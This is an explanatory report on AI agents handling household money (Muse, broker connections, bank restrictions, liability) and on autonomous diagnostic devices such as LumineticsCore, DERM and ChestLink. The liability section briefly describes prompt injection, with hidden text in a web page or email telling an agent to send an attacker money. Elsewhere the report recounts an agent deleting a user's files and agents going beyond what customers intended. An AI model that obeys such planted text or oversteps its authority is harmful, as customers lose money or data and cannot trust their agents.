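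### Muse and household spending

In September, Meta launched Muse, a personal agent for everyday life, in the United States (Meta, 2026). Muse can book travel, negotiate a lower bill or sell a car, and it keeps working after the user closes the app. A second agent, Sentinel, runs separately on the same virtual computer and must approve anything Muse does before it reaches the internet. Muse checks with the user before it sends an email or buys something. According to Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026), it can carry out lower-risk tasks without asking again once the user has authorized them.

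Muse can make purchases through Link, a digital wallet from the payments company Stripe. Stripe asks the user in the chat to approve the total of each purchase. With many shops, Link then issues a card that works only for that purchase. Link's free protections cover lost or damaged goods, price drops and returns, but not a loss from moving savings to the wrong place. Muse can also connect to Coinbase and trade cryptocurrency.

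| Service | When the customer approves | Limits she can set |
|---|---|---|
| Coinbase | Depends on the connection and the model | Amount per order and per 24 hours, choice of portfolio |
| Robinhood, trading | By default, before each trade | Money in the agent's account |
| Robinhood, card | Before each purchase, unless she sets a monthly limit instead | Monthly spending |
| Scalable Capital | Before each trade or savings plan | Read-only, restricted or full access |
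| Interactive Brokers | Before each order, unless she qualifies for autonomous trading | Cash in the agent's partition |
| Muse, shopping | Before each purchase | Which apps it can use, and for what |

### From one sentence to an order

Suppose a saver has put $30,000 into her agent's account at Robinhood and types: "Keep three months' expenses safe and invest the rest." Robinhood's *Trading with your agent* lists the tools available to the agent. It might use them like this:

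1. It requests a snapshot of the portfolio and learns that the account holds $30,000 in cash.
2. It needs her monthly expenses, but Robinhood's tools return investments and orders, not grocery bills. The model can ask her, check another connected service or guess. She once mentioned in a chat that she spends $4,000 a month, so it sets aside $12,000.
3. It decides to invest the other $18,000 in a fund that tracks the US stock market. It searches for the fund and requests a price. At $120 a share, the money buys 150 shares.
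4. It runs a simulation of the order, which returns any warnings.
5. If approvals are on, the saver sees an order for 150 shares and approves it. If she has told the agent not to ask, it skips this step.
6. It places the order, then checks the order history to see whether the purchase went through. She gets a notification on her phone.

By the time she sees the order, the agent has chosen the size of the reserve, the fund and the timing. The approval screen shows a purchase that looks sensible, and she couldn't tell from it that $4,000 a month was the wrong figure. Approving the plan in step 3 would help her more. According to Anthropic's figures, users of its coding agent rejected whole plans far more often than single actions, which suggests the same.

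The instruction doesn't define "expenses". If the saver counts only rent, food and other essentials, she may need $2,800 a month, and the agent should keep $8,400 and invest $21,600. If a $3,000 tuition bill is due next month, it should keep $15,000 and invest only the remaining $15,000.

"Safe" is just as vague. Cash in an insured bank account is safe in the sense she probably means. US government bonds are safe in the sense that the government is very unlikely to default, but funds holding long-term ones lost about 30% in 2022 as interest rates rose.

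The instruction also leaves out how much risk she can take with the rest. If stocks fell by 30%, $18,000 in a stock fund would lose $5,400. She might accept that loss if she is saving for retirement in 25 years, but it would be a serious problem if she planned to buy a house with the money in 18 months. She would have to tell the agent about such a plan. Robo-advisers usually have customers answer a questionnaire about this before investing anything. A good language model may ask too, but the brokers don't require it.

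The agent's trades can increase her tax bill. Suppose the account also holds shares worth $10,000 that cost her $6,000, and the agent sells them to buy the fund. If she has owned them for more than a year, she might owe 15% of the $4,000 gain, or $600. If she bought them eleven months ago, the gain counts as ordinary income, and at a 24% rate she owes $960. Waiting a month would have saved her $360. It might have been better to hold the fund in a retirement account, but the agent can trade only in its own account, which is taxable.

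Finally, an instruction to "keep" a reserve could apply only to today or to every month from now on. Under Coinbase's guide for agents, the customer must authorize a weekly rebalance separately, with its own schedule and trading policy. This is a sensible precaution against trades she didn't expect, but a saver who thinks the agent is watching her reserve may not notice that it acted once and stopped.

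Spending limits do little to stop an agent from carrying out a bad plan, because it can split the plan into small orders. With a Coinbase-style cap of $1,000 an order and $5,000 a day, an agent could still invest $18,000 in 18 orders over four days. The cap does give the account holder time to notice a mistake if they read the notifications.

She could instead tell the agent to keep $15,000 in cash, put the rest in a low-cost global stock fund for at least ten years, and sell nothing without asking her. This instruction is much safer, but to write it she needs most of the knowledge she hoped the agent would supply.

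### What trading contests can show

The best-known public test of language models as traders is Alpha Arena, a contest that the research firm Nof1 ran in October and November 2025. Nof1 gave six models $10,000 each in real money to trade cryptocurrency futures, with borrowing allowed, for about two and a half weeks. Bitcoin ended the contest near its starting price, so holding it would have roughly broken even.

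| Model | Result |
|---|---|
| Qwen3 Max | +22% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | +5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | −31% |
| Grok 4 | −45% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | −57% |
| GPT-5 | −63% |

Together the six turned $60,000 into about $43,000. All of these models are now obsolete, so the ranking is of historical interest only.

The contest could not show which model was the best trader. The six results have a standard deviation of about 35 percentage points. If six traders with no skill had results that followed a bell curve centred on zero with the same spread, the best of them would gain 44% on average, so Qwen's 22% gain could easily have been luck. The losses are a little more informative, because frequent trading with borrowed money runs up fees and magnifies mistakes for any trader.

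Extending a trading contest helps researchers judge an agent's skill less than one might expect. An agent that beat the stock market by an average of 3 percentage points a year would have an outstanding record by professional standards. If its lead varied by 10 points from year to year, it would still take about 44 years of results to distinguish its skill from luck with the usual 95% confidence. Researchers can shorten the wait by running many independent copies of the agent, but testing it on old prices helps much less because its training data may include information about those years.

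The brokers that have opened their platforms to AI assistants don't have evidence that this improves returns either. Scalable Capital admits it does not yet know whether it does, according to The Next Web's *Scalable Capital connects €60bn of client assets to outside AI assistants*. Coinbase tested whether models created the order the user described, which matters for safety but doesn't show whether the order was a good idea.

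A saver with $30,000 needs an agent that asks when she will need the money, leaves her emergency savings alone and avoids a needless tax bill. Agents for ordinary savers should be tested on these things, not on whether they beat the market. Researchers could do this in an afternoon by giving an agent a few hundred invented households, with the same vague instruction for each, and checking what it asked and what it bought.

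### FINRA and the FCA

The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees US brokers, discusses AI agents in its 2026 oversight report. The News International's *Your AI agent can now trade your money* (2026) summarizes FINRA's main concerns. An agent may go beyond what the user intended, and its multi-step reasoning can be hard to audit. General-purpose agents may also lack the knowledge that complex financial tasks require.

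The first two problems can combine, as in the example. If the agent sells the saver's old shares to buy the fund, she may feel that it exceeded its authority, because she asked it to invest cash, but the agent could have read "the rest" as everything beyond the reserve. Robinhood can retrieve the instruction and the trade, and Muse keeps an audit trail of its actions, but a list of actions doesn't show why the agent took them. A model can write an explanation on request, though it may not match the process that produced the trade.

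FINRA's rules bind brokers, and the companies that make ChatGPT and Claude are not brokers. It is unclear whether US market regulators can regulate an AI agent that places trades or gives investment advice. This may leave a gap in oversight, where the developer's software chooses a trade without a financial adviser's obligations and the broker executes it without checking whether it suits the customer. A human adviser who recommended the same investment would have to consider the customer's goals and capacity for loss.

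In Britain, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) opened a review in January 2026 of how AI could change retail finance in the long term, including through agents that act for consumers. Sheldon Mills, a senior FCA official, leads the review. The FCA had already said that it did not plan extra rules for AI and would rely on existing ones. The main one is the Consumer Duty, which requires financial firms to act to deliver good outcomes for retail customers. The FCA therefore has more power to act if a bank supplies the agent than if the customer uses one from a technology company outside the FCA's authority.

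### Banks that block agents

CBS News' *AI agents are roaming around consumers' bank accounts* (2026) reports that banks have detected personal AI agents operating in customers' accounts. Barmann (2026), in *Banks Are Freaking Out Over Personal AI Agents Accessing Customer Accounts*, describes banks rewriting their terms of service to ban these agents because of "unauthorized activities". "Unauthorized" could mean that the agent did something the customer did not want, or that the customer gave it access without the bank's agreement.

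*Citi and Bank of America restrict AI agents from accessing accounts* (Albu, 2026) reports that Citi does not allow outside agents to log in or carry out transactions, though customers can still give some services read-only access to their data. Bank of America wants a person to approve money leaving an account, and is restricting agents while it works out who is liable for payments they authorize. JPMorgan Chase announced a block on agents during its third-quarter results call. *Banks are locking out AI Agents and shifting the losses to customers* (Beliūnas, 2026) reports that Wells Fargo and Morgan Stanley are also restricting agents.

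Banks have a good security argument for blocking AI agents. *Major US Banks Move to Block AI Agents Over Account Access Concerns* (Abdullahi, 2026) reports that their concerns include credentials and permissions. A customer who gives an agent her password lets it do everything she can do herself, from reading a statement to emptying the account. The brokers' connections are narrower, since the agent gets a list of permitted tools and the broker can refuse anything else.

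Banks also have a commercial motive for blocking agents. According to Albu, they have told regulators that agents could move customers' idle deposits into products that pay more. A bank that cared only about security could build its own narrow connection for agents, and some may be doing so. Beliūnas reports that some of the banks now blocking agents are helping to design official access for Meta.

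There is good evidence that agents have gained access to bank accounts, but so far little evidence that their mistakes have cost customers money. These services are only months old, and a firm whose terms make the customer responsible has no reason to publish a count of such losses. The best-known mishap happened outside banking, when an agent called OpenClaw deleted files from the computer of Meta's Summer Yue after she gave it access to her email, according to a post by Yue reported by Axios.

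### When the agent misreads the customer

Suppose a saver asks an agent to pay her $84 electricity bill from her bank account, and it pays $840. Under Regulation E, the US rule on electronic payments from consumer accounts, a customer who quickly reports a stolen card or password loses at most $50. That limit applies only to unauthorized transfers, so it covers her only if the $840 payment counts as unauthorized.

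As an exception to the rule, if a customer gives someone her card or password, that person's transfers count as authorized until she tells the bank to stop accepting them. Under the official commentary, she is liable even if the person exceeds the authority she gave. For example, the bank owes her nothing if she lends her nephew a card to withdraw $50 and he takes $500.

Beliūnas argues that a customer who shares her password with an AI agent can become liable for losses, just as she can when she shares it with a person. The comparison is not exact, because Regulation E refers to a "person", which can be a human being or an organization, and an AI agent is neither. A court could treat the agent's developer as the person she shared the password with, or it could treat the agent as a tool, like a browser that fills in forms, in which case she made the payment herself by mistake. She would probably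 bear the loss either way.

Her best reply is that she agreed to pay $84 and never agreed to the other $756. But the bank received a valid login and an instruction for a definite sum, and it could not have known what she had typed to the agent. The argument seems stronger against the developer, whose product made the mistake and who could have built in a check. She would have to rely on her contract with the developer or on general liability law, which is slower and less certain than a refund from the bank. She might also ask the electricity company for the money back.

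The answer is less clear if an outsider deceives the agent. An attacker can hide text in a web page or email that tells any agent reading it to send him money. The customer didn't want this payment, and the attacker benefits from it. If he had tricked her into revealing her password and made the transfer himself, US regulators would treat it as unauthorized. In this case, he got her own agent to use the password and never had it himself. Courts and regulators haven't settled which rule applies.

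The banks' new terms of service won't necessarily decide these cases, because a bank can't contract out of the legal protection against unauthorized transfers or increase a customer's liability for carelessness. It can close her account, though, which may deter her from using an agent just as well. The test is different in British law, where a payment is authorized only if the payer consented to it in the way she had agreed with her bank. It is just as unsettled there whether an agent's click counts as her consent.

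Regulation E does not cover buying shares through a broker, so it would not help the saver if her agent invested too much of her reserve. Her contract with the broker would matter more, and all four brokers' terms put that loss on her. Approving a specific order also weakens her case, because she can hardly claim that the agent bought 150 shares without permission after she tapped "approve", even if she never understood why it chose that number.

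### If many agents move money at once

Customers of JPMorgan Chase, Wells Fargo and Bank of America hold about $1.6 trillion in US deposits that earn no interest, according to Financial Times figures cited in PYMNTS's *AI Agents Wake Up $1.6 Trillion in Sleepy Bank Deposits* (2026). PYMNTS describes agents moving household cash from accounts that pay 0.1% to ones that pay 3.3% to 5%. That would raise the yearly interest on the saver's $12,000 reserve from $12 to between $396 and $600. This is probably the most useful thing an agent could do for her, because it requires no skill at predicting markets and adds little risk if the new account is insured.

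The banks would lose what the savers gain. If customers moved a tenth of the $1.6 trillion elsewhere and the three banks had to replace it with funding at 3.3% interest, the banks would pay about $5.3 billion more a year. People and businesses couldn't move all of the money, because they need some of it for upcoming bills.

The larger figures in circulation are forecasts. *Will AI agents like Muse mean the end of personal finance?* (The Investor, 2026) cites a Financial Times estimate that US banks could lose $500 billion in market value if the $20 trillion in US bank accounts always went where it earned most. The Investor thinks this estimate is probably too high because the banks will respond. JPMorgan's planned response includes Smart Cash, a tool meant to keep clients' money with the bank by moving it automatically between checking accounts and higher-yielding brokerage products.

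McKinsey's *The end of inertia* cites Yu'e Bao, a Chinese money-market fund that made it easy to earn interest on idle cash. By 2017 its users had moved $268 billion into it without AI agents. But people have also overestimated such shifts. In 1999, pundits predicted that internet-only banks would dominate US retail deposits within a decade, according to Open Banker's *Who Does the Agent Work For?*. Instead, the old banks went online, and none of the internet-only banks of that time survived as an independent company.

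A person who sees a better savings rate on a website still has to open an account and fill in forms, and most people put it off. Agents might differ from a good website because they can do this work every month without delay. How much money moves will depend on whether banks give agents access and how many people trust them with the task, neither of which anyone can measure yet.

The speed of withdrawals could be a bigger danger than the total. Banks lend deposits out for years and count on most customers leaving their money where it is. In March 2023, customers of Silicon Valley Bank withdrew $42 billion in one day, mostly without AI. If a million agents ran on the same model and read the same alarming news story, many could decide within minutes to withdraw their users' money. Deposit insurance would give small savers little reason to withdraw, but an agent told only to "keep my money safe"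 might move the money anyway. Requiring a person to approve each withdrawal would slow this down if people considered each request before approving it.

FINRA is similarly concerned that trading agents with the same information may all buy or sell together, The News International reports. One of Interactive Brokers' sample instructions for agents is to close any stock position that falls 15% below what the customer paid. If customers bought at different times and prices, their sales would be spread out. But if a popular model recommended the same share to thousands of people in the same week, a 15% fall would trigger all their sales at about the same price, which could push the share down further. Each agent would have followed its customer's instruction, so a reviewer looking at one account at a time would find nothing wrong.

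## Devices that diagnose without a clinician: eyes, skin and chest X-rays

Results from a few medical devices now reach patients without a clinician checking them. These devices are classifiers, not agents, and the main examples look for diabetic eye disease, skin cancer and abnormal chest X-rays.

### An eye test at the family doctor's

Diabetes can damage the small blood vessels of the retina. This damage, called diabetic retinopathy, is a leading cause of blindness in working-age adults, though early treatment can often stop it from getting worse. Fewer than half of Americans with diabetes have their eyes examined as often as guidelines recommend. In April 2018 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorized IDx-DR, now called LumineticsCore, to detect the disease without a specialist reading the retinal images. It was the first autonomous diagnostic AI the agency had authorized in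 any field of medicine.

A staff member at the practice takes two photographs of each eye, one centered on the optic nerve and one on the point of sharpest vision. An algorithm checks within seconds whether the four images are good enough. After three failed attempts, the device recommends drops to widen the pupils. Once the images pass, a second algorithm looks for signs of the disease, such as bleeding, fatty deposits and tiny bulges in the blood vessels, and combines them into a single result.

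If the device detects "more than mild" disease, the practice refers the patient to an eye specialist. If it doesn't, the patient should be tested again in a year. The device's only other possible result is that the images are too poor to use. It does not recommend treatment.

*Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system* (Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues, 2018) reports the trial behind the authorization. In 2017 the researchers enrolled 900 adults with diabetes but no known retinopathy at ten primary care practices. Staff who had never photographed an eye operated the device after four hours of training. Expert photographers then took wider, stereoscopic images of the same eyes. Three readers at a specialist center in Wisconsin graded these images by majority vote, without seeing the device's results.

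Of the 819 participants with complete results, 198 had more than mild disease, and the device found 173 of them. It cleared 556 of the other 621. After statistical adjustment, its sensitivity was 87.2% and its specificity 90.7%, above the targets of 85% and 82.5% that the researchers had discussed with the FDA.

IDx, the company that made the device, paid for the trial, but an outside firm kept the software locked and denied the company access to the results until the trial ended. Missing data are a bigger weakness. Forty people had no completed grading from the Wisconsin center, and if the device was wrong about all of them, its sensitivity would be only 80.7%.

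Most of the 25 people the device missed had less advanced disease. Photographs showed sight-threatening disease in 38 participants, and the device missed one of them. Adding scans that show swelling in the retina raised that group to 51, of whom the device missed four. In earlier studies, ophthalmologists who examined the eye directly found 33% to 73% of cases by the same grading scale, so the device was at least as good as the examination many patients would otherwise get.

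The trial deliberately recruited extra people with poorly controlled blood sugar. Among the 500 others with complete results, 97 had more than mild disease, or 19.4%. If 1,000 patients like them take the test, the results should look like this:

| | Has the disease | Does not | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 169 | 75 | 244 |
| Cleared | 25 | 731 | 756 |

About seven in ten of the flagged patients have the disease, and so do about one in 30 of those cleared. The 75 patients wrongly flagged will each see a specialist, who will find little or nothing wrong. The 25 missed patients could be diagnosed in a year, if they come back. In practice, around 40 of the 1,000 would get no result because their images were poor, and would still need an ordinary eye examination.

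The device also checks for only one condition. Eleven participants had an enlarged optic cup, a possible sign of glaucoma, and six of them received a negative result. The device was not designed to find glaucoma, but a patient who hears that her eye test was clear may think her eyes are healthy.

### More eye examinations, but not yet proof of better sight

A moderately accurate test can still help if the usual alternative is no test at all. In *Autonomous artificial intelligence increases screening and follow-up for diabetic retinopathy in youth*, Wolf, Channa and colleagues (2024) randomly assigned 164 people aged 8 to 21 with diabetes to either an AI eye test during a visit to the diabetes clinic or a referral to an eye specialist and a talk about why the examination mattered.

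All 81 people in the AI group completed an examination, compared with 18 of 82 (22%) in the referral group within six months. Testing people on the spot helps explain the 100% completion rate, and it is also the main advantage of a device that needs no specialist.

The device flagged 25 of the 81, and 16 of those (64%) then saw an eye specialist. Wolf and colleagues compare this with the 22% in the referral group, but a young person who has just received an abnormal result has a stronger reason to go than one who is due for a routine check. Similar numbers saw a specialist in the two groups (16 and 18), but none of the 18 in the referral group had eye disease, so the AI may have made better use of the specialists' time.

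The device still raised many false alarms. A retina specialist who reviewed the AI group's images put its sensitivity at 100% and its specificity at 78.9%, which implies that about 15 of the 25 flagged patients were healthy. Nine of the 25 did not see a specialist within six months. The trial was too small and short to show whether the test saved anyone's sight. The FDA had not cleared the device for people under 22.

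### Present use of LumineticsCore, and who is liable

The manufacturer, now called Digital Diagnostics, reports that more than 1,000 clinics have the device, according to *Artificial intelligence in retinal care*. The result goes straight into the patient's health record, according to *Determinants for scalable adoption of autonomous AI*. The company has also developed a version for a cheaper handheld camera that needs only one image per eye. *Mitigation of AI adoption bias through an improved autonomous AI system* tested this version at eight primary care practices in 2023. Competitors include EyeArt, which the FDA cleared in 2020, and AEYE-DS. Dvey-Aharon, Livne and colleagues (2026) tested AEYE-DS in more than 1,200 patients in *Autonomous AI-driven point-of-care screening for diabetic retinopathy*.

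Digital Diagnostics accepts liability by contract in place of the clinicians who use its device. *Artificial intelligence in retinal care* calls this innovative but exceptional. The brokers' terms for AI agents do the opposite and leave the losses with the customer. A company can more easily accept liability for a device with one narrow task, because a trial has already measured how often it fails. The clinic's staff are also unlikely to catch a mistake, since they are not trained to read the images.

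The contract doesn't necessarily stop a patient from suing her doctor, and it probably would not protect a clinic that received a correct warning and forgot to refer her.

### How DERM clears a mole

DERM, made by the London company Skin Analytics, can discharge patients of Britain's National Health Service (NHS) from urgent skin cancer referrals without a dermatologist seeing them. NHS skin clinics are overloaded. NICE, the public body that assesses treatments and technologies for the NHS, reports in *Artificial intelligence (AI) technologies for assessing and triaging skin lesions* (2025) that only about 6% of urgent referrals turn out to be skin cancer, while people with painful conditions such as psoriasis wait for appointments.

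After a family doctor decides that a skin lesion needs an urgent check, a nurse, healthcare assistant or photographer takes pictures of it with a smartphone and a magnifying lens. DERM assigns the lesion to one of seven categories: three kinds of skin cancer, three kinds of lesion that are or may become precancerous, and "benign". If a lesion has features of more than one category, DERM assigns it to the most serious.

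If the result is "benign", the patient leaves the urgent pathway. For any other result, an NHS dermatologist reviews the case remotely and decides what to do.

About a quarter of lesions on the urgent pathway are not eligible for assessment by DERM. The software is only for adults, and it can't assess lesions under hair or nails, on the palms or soles, or on mucous membranes. For safety, someone has to recognize an unsuitable lesion before the software gives an answer.

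### What NICE decided

On May 1, 2025, NICE allowed the NHS to use DERM for three years while the company gathers more evidence. According to NHS England's *AI based skin lesion analysis technology*, NICE's committee had at first recommended only more research. NICE can withdraw its permission if the company fails to produce the evidence, and it will review DERM again when the three years end.

NICE also requires a health professional to review the results of patients with black or brown skin. Skin cancer is much rarer in these groups, so there are few cases on which to test the software. One of the main studies included no patients with black skin, and in another they made up 1%. The company's data showed no missed cancers in people with darker skin, but NICE considered the numbers too small to rely on. According to Skin Analytics' *Deploying DERM in NHS Secondary Care*, its platform automatically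 sends these cases, about 2% to 4% of patients, to a clinician.

Patients must give informed consent before DERM analyzes their images. NHS England also advises hospitals to consider having a clinician check DERM's results at first, and to let DERM act alone once they are confident in how they use it. West Middlesex University Hospital (2025) announced in July 2025 that its system could discharge patients without a dermatologist's input.

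NICE's *Evidence generation plan for artificial intelligence (AI) technologies* (2025) lists the evidence the company still has to provide. The committee will not approve routine use without better data on accuracy in darker skin and on whether DERM reduces the NHS's workload. NICE reviewed the guidance in March 2026 and left its recommendations unchanged.

The NHS is expanding its use of DERM before that evidence is available. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *NHS South East rolls out skin cancer AI that discharges patients alone* that 25 NHS trusts, the organizations that run hospitals, were already using it by October 2026. All 18 trusts in the South East region are now adopting it, which will extend it to nine million more people. That rollout lasts three years, so it should end in late 2029, more than a year after the three-year period NICE allowed. NICE had advised the NHS to consider the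 NICE review when agreeing contract lengths.

### How many cancers DERM misses

Suppose 1,000 people with eligible lesions go through DERM and 60 have skin cancer, the 6% that NICE reports for urgent referrals in general. In company data from NHS clinics, which NICE considered, the sensitivity was 97%, so DERM finds 58 cancers and misses two. The company assumes a specificity of 42% in its economic model, so DERM discharges 395 of the 940 people without cancer and sends the other 545 to a dermatologist. About one in 200 of the 397 people it discharges in total has cancer.

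The company's monitoring produced the same result. McLauchlan, Jacklin and colleagues report in *Real-world performance of a CE Class III Artificial Intelligence* that 99.5% of the lesions DERM cleared were not cancer and 99.9% were not melanoma, the most dangerous common type. These percentages sound better than they are, because 94% of the people referred don't have cancer.

Sensitivity is a better guide to how well DERM finds cancer. Skin Analytics' *Over 260,000 patients assessed across the UK* reports a sensitivity of 98% for 9,742 skin cancers between December 2023 and November 2025, and 97% for the 1,889 melanomas among them. DERM therefore missed roughly 200 cancers, including nearly 60 melanomas, though human reviewers may have caught some of them.

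Such figures depend on finding out what happened to each patient. If DERM discharges someone with cancer, the company can count the mistake only if a doctor later diagnoses the cancer and the company hears of it. The earlier data that NICE considered covered 85,955 lesions, but only 27,747 came from hospital use of a recent version and had an outcome that could be used to calculate sensitivity.

The best independent check of DERM comes from a hospital in north-west England where dermatologists reviewed every case that it would have discharged. *Real-world diagnostic performance of artificial intelligence in skin cancer screening* (Earnshaw, Cheung and colleagues, 2026) covers the first 1,230 lesions that DERM assessed there from November 2024. Dermatologists remotely reviewed 311 lesions for which DERM had suggested a diagnosis. They discharged 231 and arranged appointments for the other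 80, of which 35 led to biopsies. Four lesions that DERM had labeled benign were cancers: one squamous cell carcinoma, which can spread, and three basal cell carcinomas, which rarely do.

The hospital's procedure suggests that DERM would have discharged nearly all of the 311. If so, it would have missed about one cancer for every 78 discharges, compared with the company's rate of one in 200. With so few cases, the gap may be due to chance. At the company's rate, a group of this size would contain four or more missed cancers about one time in 14. Some of the 231 patients whom the dermatologists discharged may also have had cancer that nobody has found yet.

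Earnshaw and colleagues conclude that it may be too early to remove human review. That depends partly on what the review costs. Skin Analytics charges £17 for its own dermatologists to check a case, so checking 311 cases would cost about £5,300, or £1,300 for each cancer caught. The hospital also had to see 80 more patients, which used up some of the time DERM was meant to save. In another study that NICE considered, reviewers overturned 40% to 50% of DERM's proposed discharges.

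Dermatologists miss cancers too. In one study, DERM found 94% of cancers and dermatologists working from images found 97%. In another, DERM found 96% and dermatologists who saw the patients found 94%. The margins of error overlapped, and NICE found no evidence that DERM was less sensitive, although neither study was designed to show that the two were equally good. The clearest difference was that DERM raised more false alarms in the second study, where it cleared 45% of the lesions that were not cancer and the dermatologists cleared 77%.

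Even a low error rate matters when millions of people are eligible. English doctors made over 650,000 urgent skin cancer referrals in 2023/24, and NHS England expects DERM to discharge about 30% of cases, which would be about 195,000 people a year if it were used everywhere. At the company's error rates, nearly 1,000 of them would have skin cancer, including around 200 with melanoma. Dermatologists might miss just as many, but their mistakes would vary from doctor to doctor, while a flaw in DERM would affect every hospital that used it.

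### What happens to discharged patients

According to NICE's *AI skin cancer detection system gets green light for conditional NHS use*, a patient whom DERM clears gets her result with written advice from a health professional to keep watching the lesion and seek help if it changes or worries her. Nobody schedules another check, so if the result was wrong, her safety depends on her noticing a change and acting on it. Some people will stop watching a lesion because they were told it was "benign".

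Lay members of NICE's committee expected that some patients would distrust a result from AI alone and go back to their family doctor. That would protect some people whose cancer the AI had missed, but it would also reduce the savings.

Patients discharged from the urgent pathway may also be left without a diagnosis. DERM recognizes only a few types of harmless lesion, while a dermatologist might identify and treat an inflammatory condition at the same appointment. These patients may have to join the routine queue, which moves the work elsewhere in the NHS.

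Evidence on waiting times is mixed so far. Carson, Fleming and colleagues, in *Real-world effectiveness of AI-assisted lesion triage on cancer waiting times*, examined 24 NHS trusts and found no consistent fall in the share of patients who waited more than 28 days for a diagnosis. Some trusts improved and others got worse. Skin Analytics' *NHS England South East roll out AI skin cancer checks* (2026) lists a study by Chelsea and Westminster Hospital under the headline that DERM frees up 62% more dermatologist capacity. Both can be true, because a hospital can use the time it saves on patients outside the urgent queue.

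### Chest X-rays: software that reports only the normal ones

ChestLink, made by the Lithuanian company Oxipit, reports a chest X-ray as normal without a radiologist if it is highly confident that the image shows none of the dozens of abnormalities it looks for. It leaves every other X-ray to a radiologist, including those that are probably normal. It received European certification for autonomous use in 2022.

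In a 2023 study in *Radiology*, Louis Plesner and colleagues tested ChestLink on past chest X-rays of 1,529 patients from four Danish hospitals. Specialist radiologists judged 429 of the X-rays normal, and ChestLink correctly cleared 120 of them. That is 28% of the normal X-rays but only 7.8% of the total, because most of the X-rays were abnormal.

ChestLink also cleared ten of the 1,100 abnormal X-rays, including one of the 617 with a critical finding. Its sensitivity was 99.1% for any abnormality and 99.8% for critical findings. But of the 130 X-rays it would have reported as normal, ten (one in 13) were abnormal.

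The figure was one in 13 because the patients in the test were very sick. Suppose 1,000 people have X-rays and 800 of them are normal, as might happen in a family practice. At the same sensitivity and specificity, ChestLink would clear about 226 X-rays and be wrong about two of them. It would save more work and make fewer mistakes than in the test, though its accuracy might differ in healthier patients.

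The radiologists' original reports mentioned an abnormality in only 72% of the abnormal cases. Some omissions may have been deliberate, since a radiologist may not repeat a minor finding that the patient's doctor already knows about. Even so, ChestLink was clearly more cautious than the radiologists.

### A narrow question, a fixed output and the right to abstain

All three devices leave some cases to people, but they limit the risk of a wrong answer in different ways.

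| Device | What it can settle alone | What it leaves to people | Next check after a wrong all-clear |
|---|---|---|---|
| LumineticsCore | Whether eye disease is more than mild | Patients it flags, unusable images | Another test in a year |
| DERM | That a lesion is benign | Any other result, ineligible lesions | None, unless the patient comes back |
| ChestLink | That an X-ray is normal | Every other X-ray | The doctor who ordered the X-ray |

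LumineticsCore relies mainly on having a narrow task. It tests for one disease in people who already have diabetes, so a trial of a few hundred people could measure its errors fairly well. Repeating the test each year also helps. If each test missed 13% of cases at random, less than 2% of cases would be missed twice in a row. The real figure is probably higher, because an eye that is hard to read one year may be hard to read the next.

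DERM covers several diseases, and its safety depends more on its fixed set of outputs. Each label leads to a route that the hospital has chosen in advance, and doubtful lesions get the more serious label. The hospital still has to choose those routes well. Earnshaw and colleagues found three cancers, including an invasive melanoma, among lesions that DERM had labeled as actinic keratosis, a kind of sun damage. Those patients saw a dermatologist anyway, but they might have had to wait at a hospital that treated the label as low priority.

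ChestLink leaves an X-ray to a radiologist unless it is confident enough to clear it. Its makers can reduce its errors by raising the confidence required, but then it clears fewer X-rays, and in the Danish hospitals it already left more than nine in ten to the radiologists. Like any form of escalation, this doesn't catch confident mistakes, so a hospital would still need radiologists to read a random sample of the X-rays ChestLink clears.

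### Where the FDA draws the line

US law distinguishes software that supports a clinician from software that is itself a medical device. Under the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, the FDA does not regulate software for clinicians as a device if it meets four conditions:

1. It does not analyze a medical image or a signal, such as a heart trace.
2. It works with ordinary medical information, such as patient records and treatment guidelines.
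3. It makes recommendations to a health professional, not to a patient.
4. The professional can review the basis for each recommendation, so that she does not have to rely primarily on the software.

A program that reads a patient's record and suggests three possible diagnoses to her doctor, with reasons, can meet all four conditions. If it gives the same list to the patient, it fails the third. LumineticsCore fails the first because it analyzes photographs, so it would still be a device even if a specialist checked every result.

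The FDA authorizes each device for a stated use. Most AI that reads medical images is authorized to assist a clinician who also looks at the image, but LumineticsCore is authorized to give a result without a clinician. To get this permission, a company has to show that the software is accurate enough by itself when its intended operators use it. This is why the trial used newly trained practice staff instead of expert photographers.

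In January 2026 the FDA revised its guidance on software that supports clinicians. Under its 2022 guidance, a program that gave the doctor a single recommendation, instead of a list of options, counted as a device. The agency now says it does not intend to enforce the device rules against such a program if only one option is clinically appropriate and the program meets the other conditions.

The change is sensible when only one treatment is reasonable, since listing poor alternatives helps nobody. But the program has to determine that there is only one, and a doctor in a hurry may accept a single answer without checking the reasons. The new guidance cannot change the act, so software that analyzes images or gives diagnoses to patients is still outside the exemption.

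### A chatbot that took patients' histories

Unlike devices that answer one narrow question, conversational AI lets patients describe any symptom in their own words and chooses what to ask next. In 2026 Google's researchers reported a trial of AMIE, their diagnostic chatbot, with 100 adults who had urgent care appointments at an American teaching hospital. Up to five days before the appointment, patients described their symptoms to AMIE in a text chat. It asked questions and suggested possible diagnoses to discuss with the doctor, who could read its output beforehand.

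People supervised AMIE much more closely than the three devices. A person watched every conversation live and could stop it if the patient seemed to be in danger or AMIE gave harmful advice. A doctor then saw every patient and made the diagnosis and treatment decisions. AMIE could not discharge anyone or prescribe anything, unlike the AI in Utah's prescription pilot. It could still affect a patient's care by changing what the doctor knew and considered before the appointment.

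The supervisors never had to stop a conversation. When researchers checked the patients' records eight weeks later, AMIE's list of possible diagnoses had included the final diagnosis in 90% of cases and had ranked it in the top three in 75%. Reviewers who did not know who had written each plan rated the diagnoses of AMIE and the doctors about equally, but found the doctors' treatment plans more practical and better value for money.

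The trial had no comparison group, so it can't show whether talking to AMIE helped patients. It was also too small to establish that the chatbot is safe without a supervisor. Even if one conversation in 50 needed an interruption, there would be about a 13% chance of seeing none in 100 conversations. A long list of diagnoses is more useful to a doctor, who can examine the patient and rule most of them out, than to a patient who has to decide alone whether to go to the hospital.

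## Utah's pilot for renewing prescriptions by AI

Since January 2026, people in Utah have been able to ask an AI system made by Doctronic to renew a prescription. The system questions the patient and decides whether a renewal is appropriate. Doctronic's contract with the state would eventually let the system send renewals to a pharmacy before a doctor reviews them. In August 2026, doctors were still approving every renewal, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*, although news reports often call the system autonomous.

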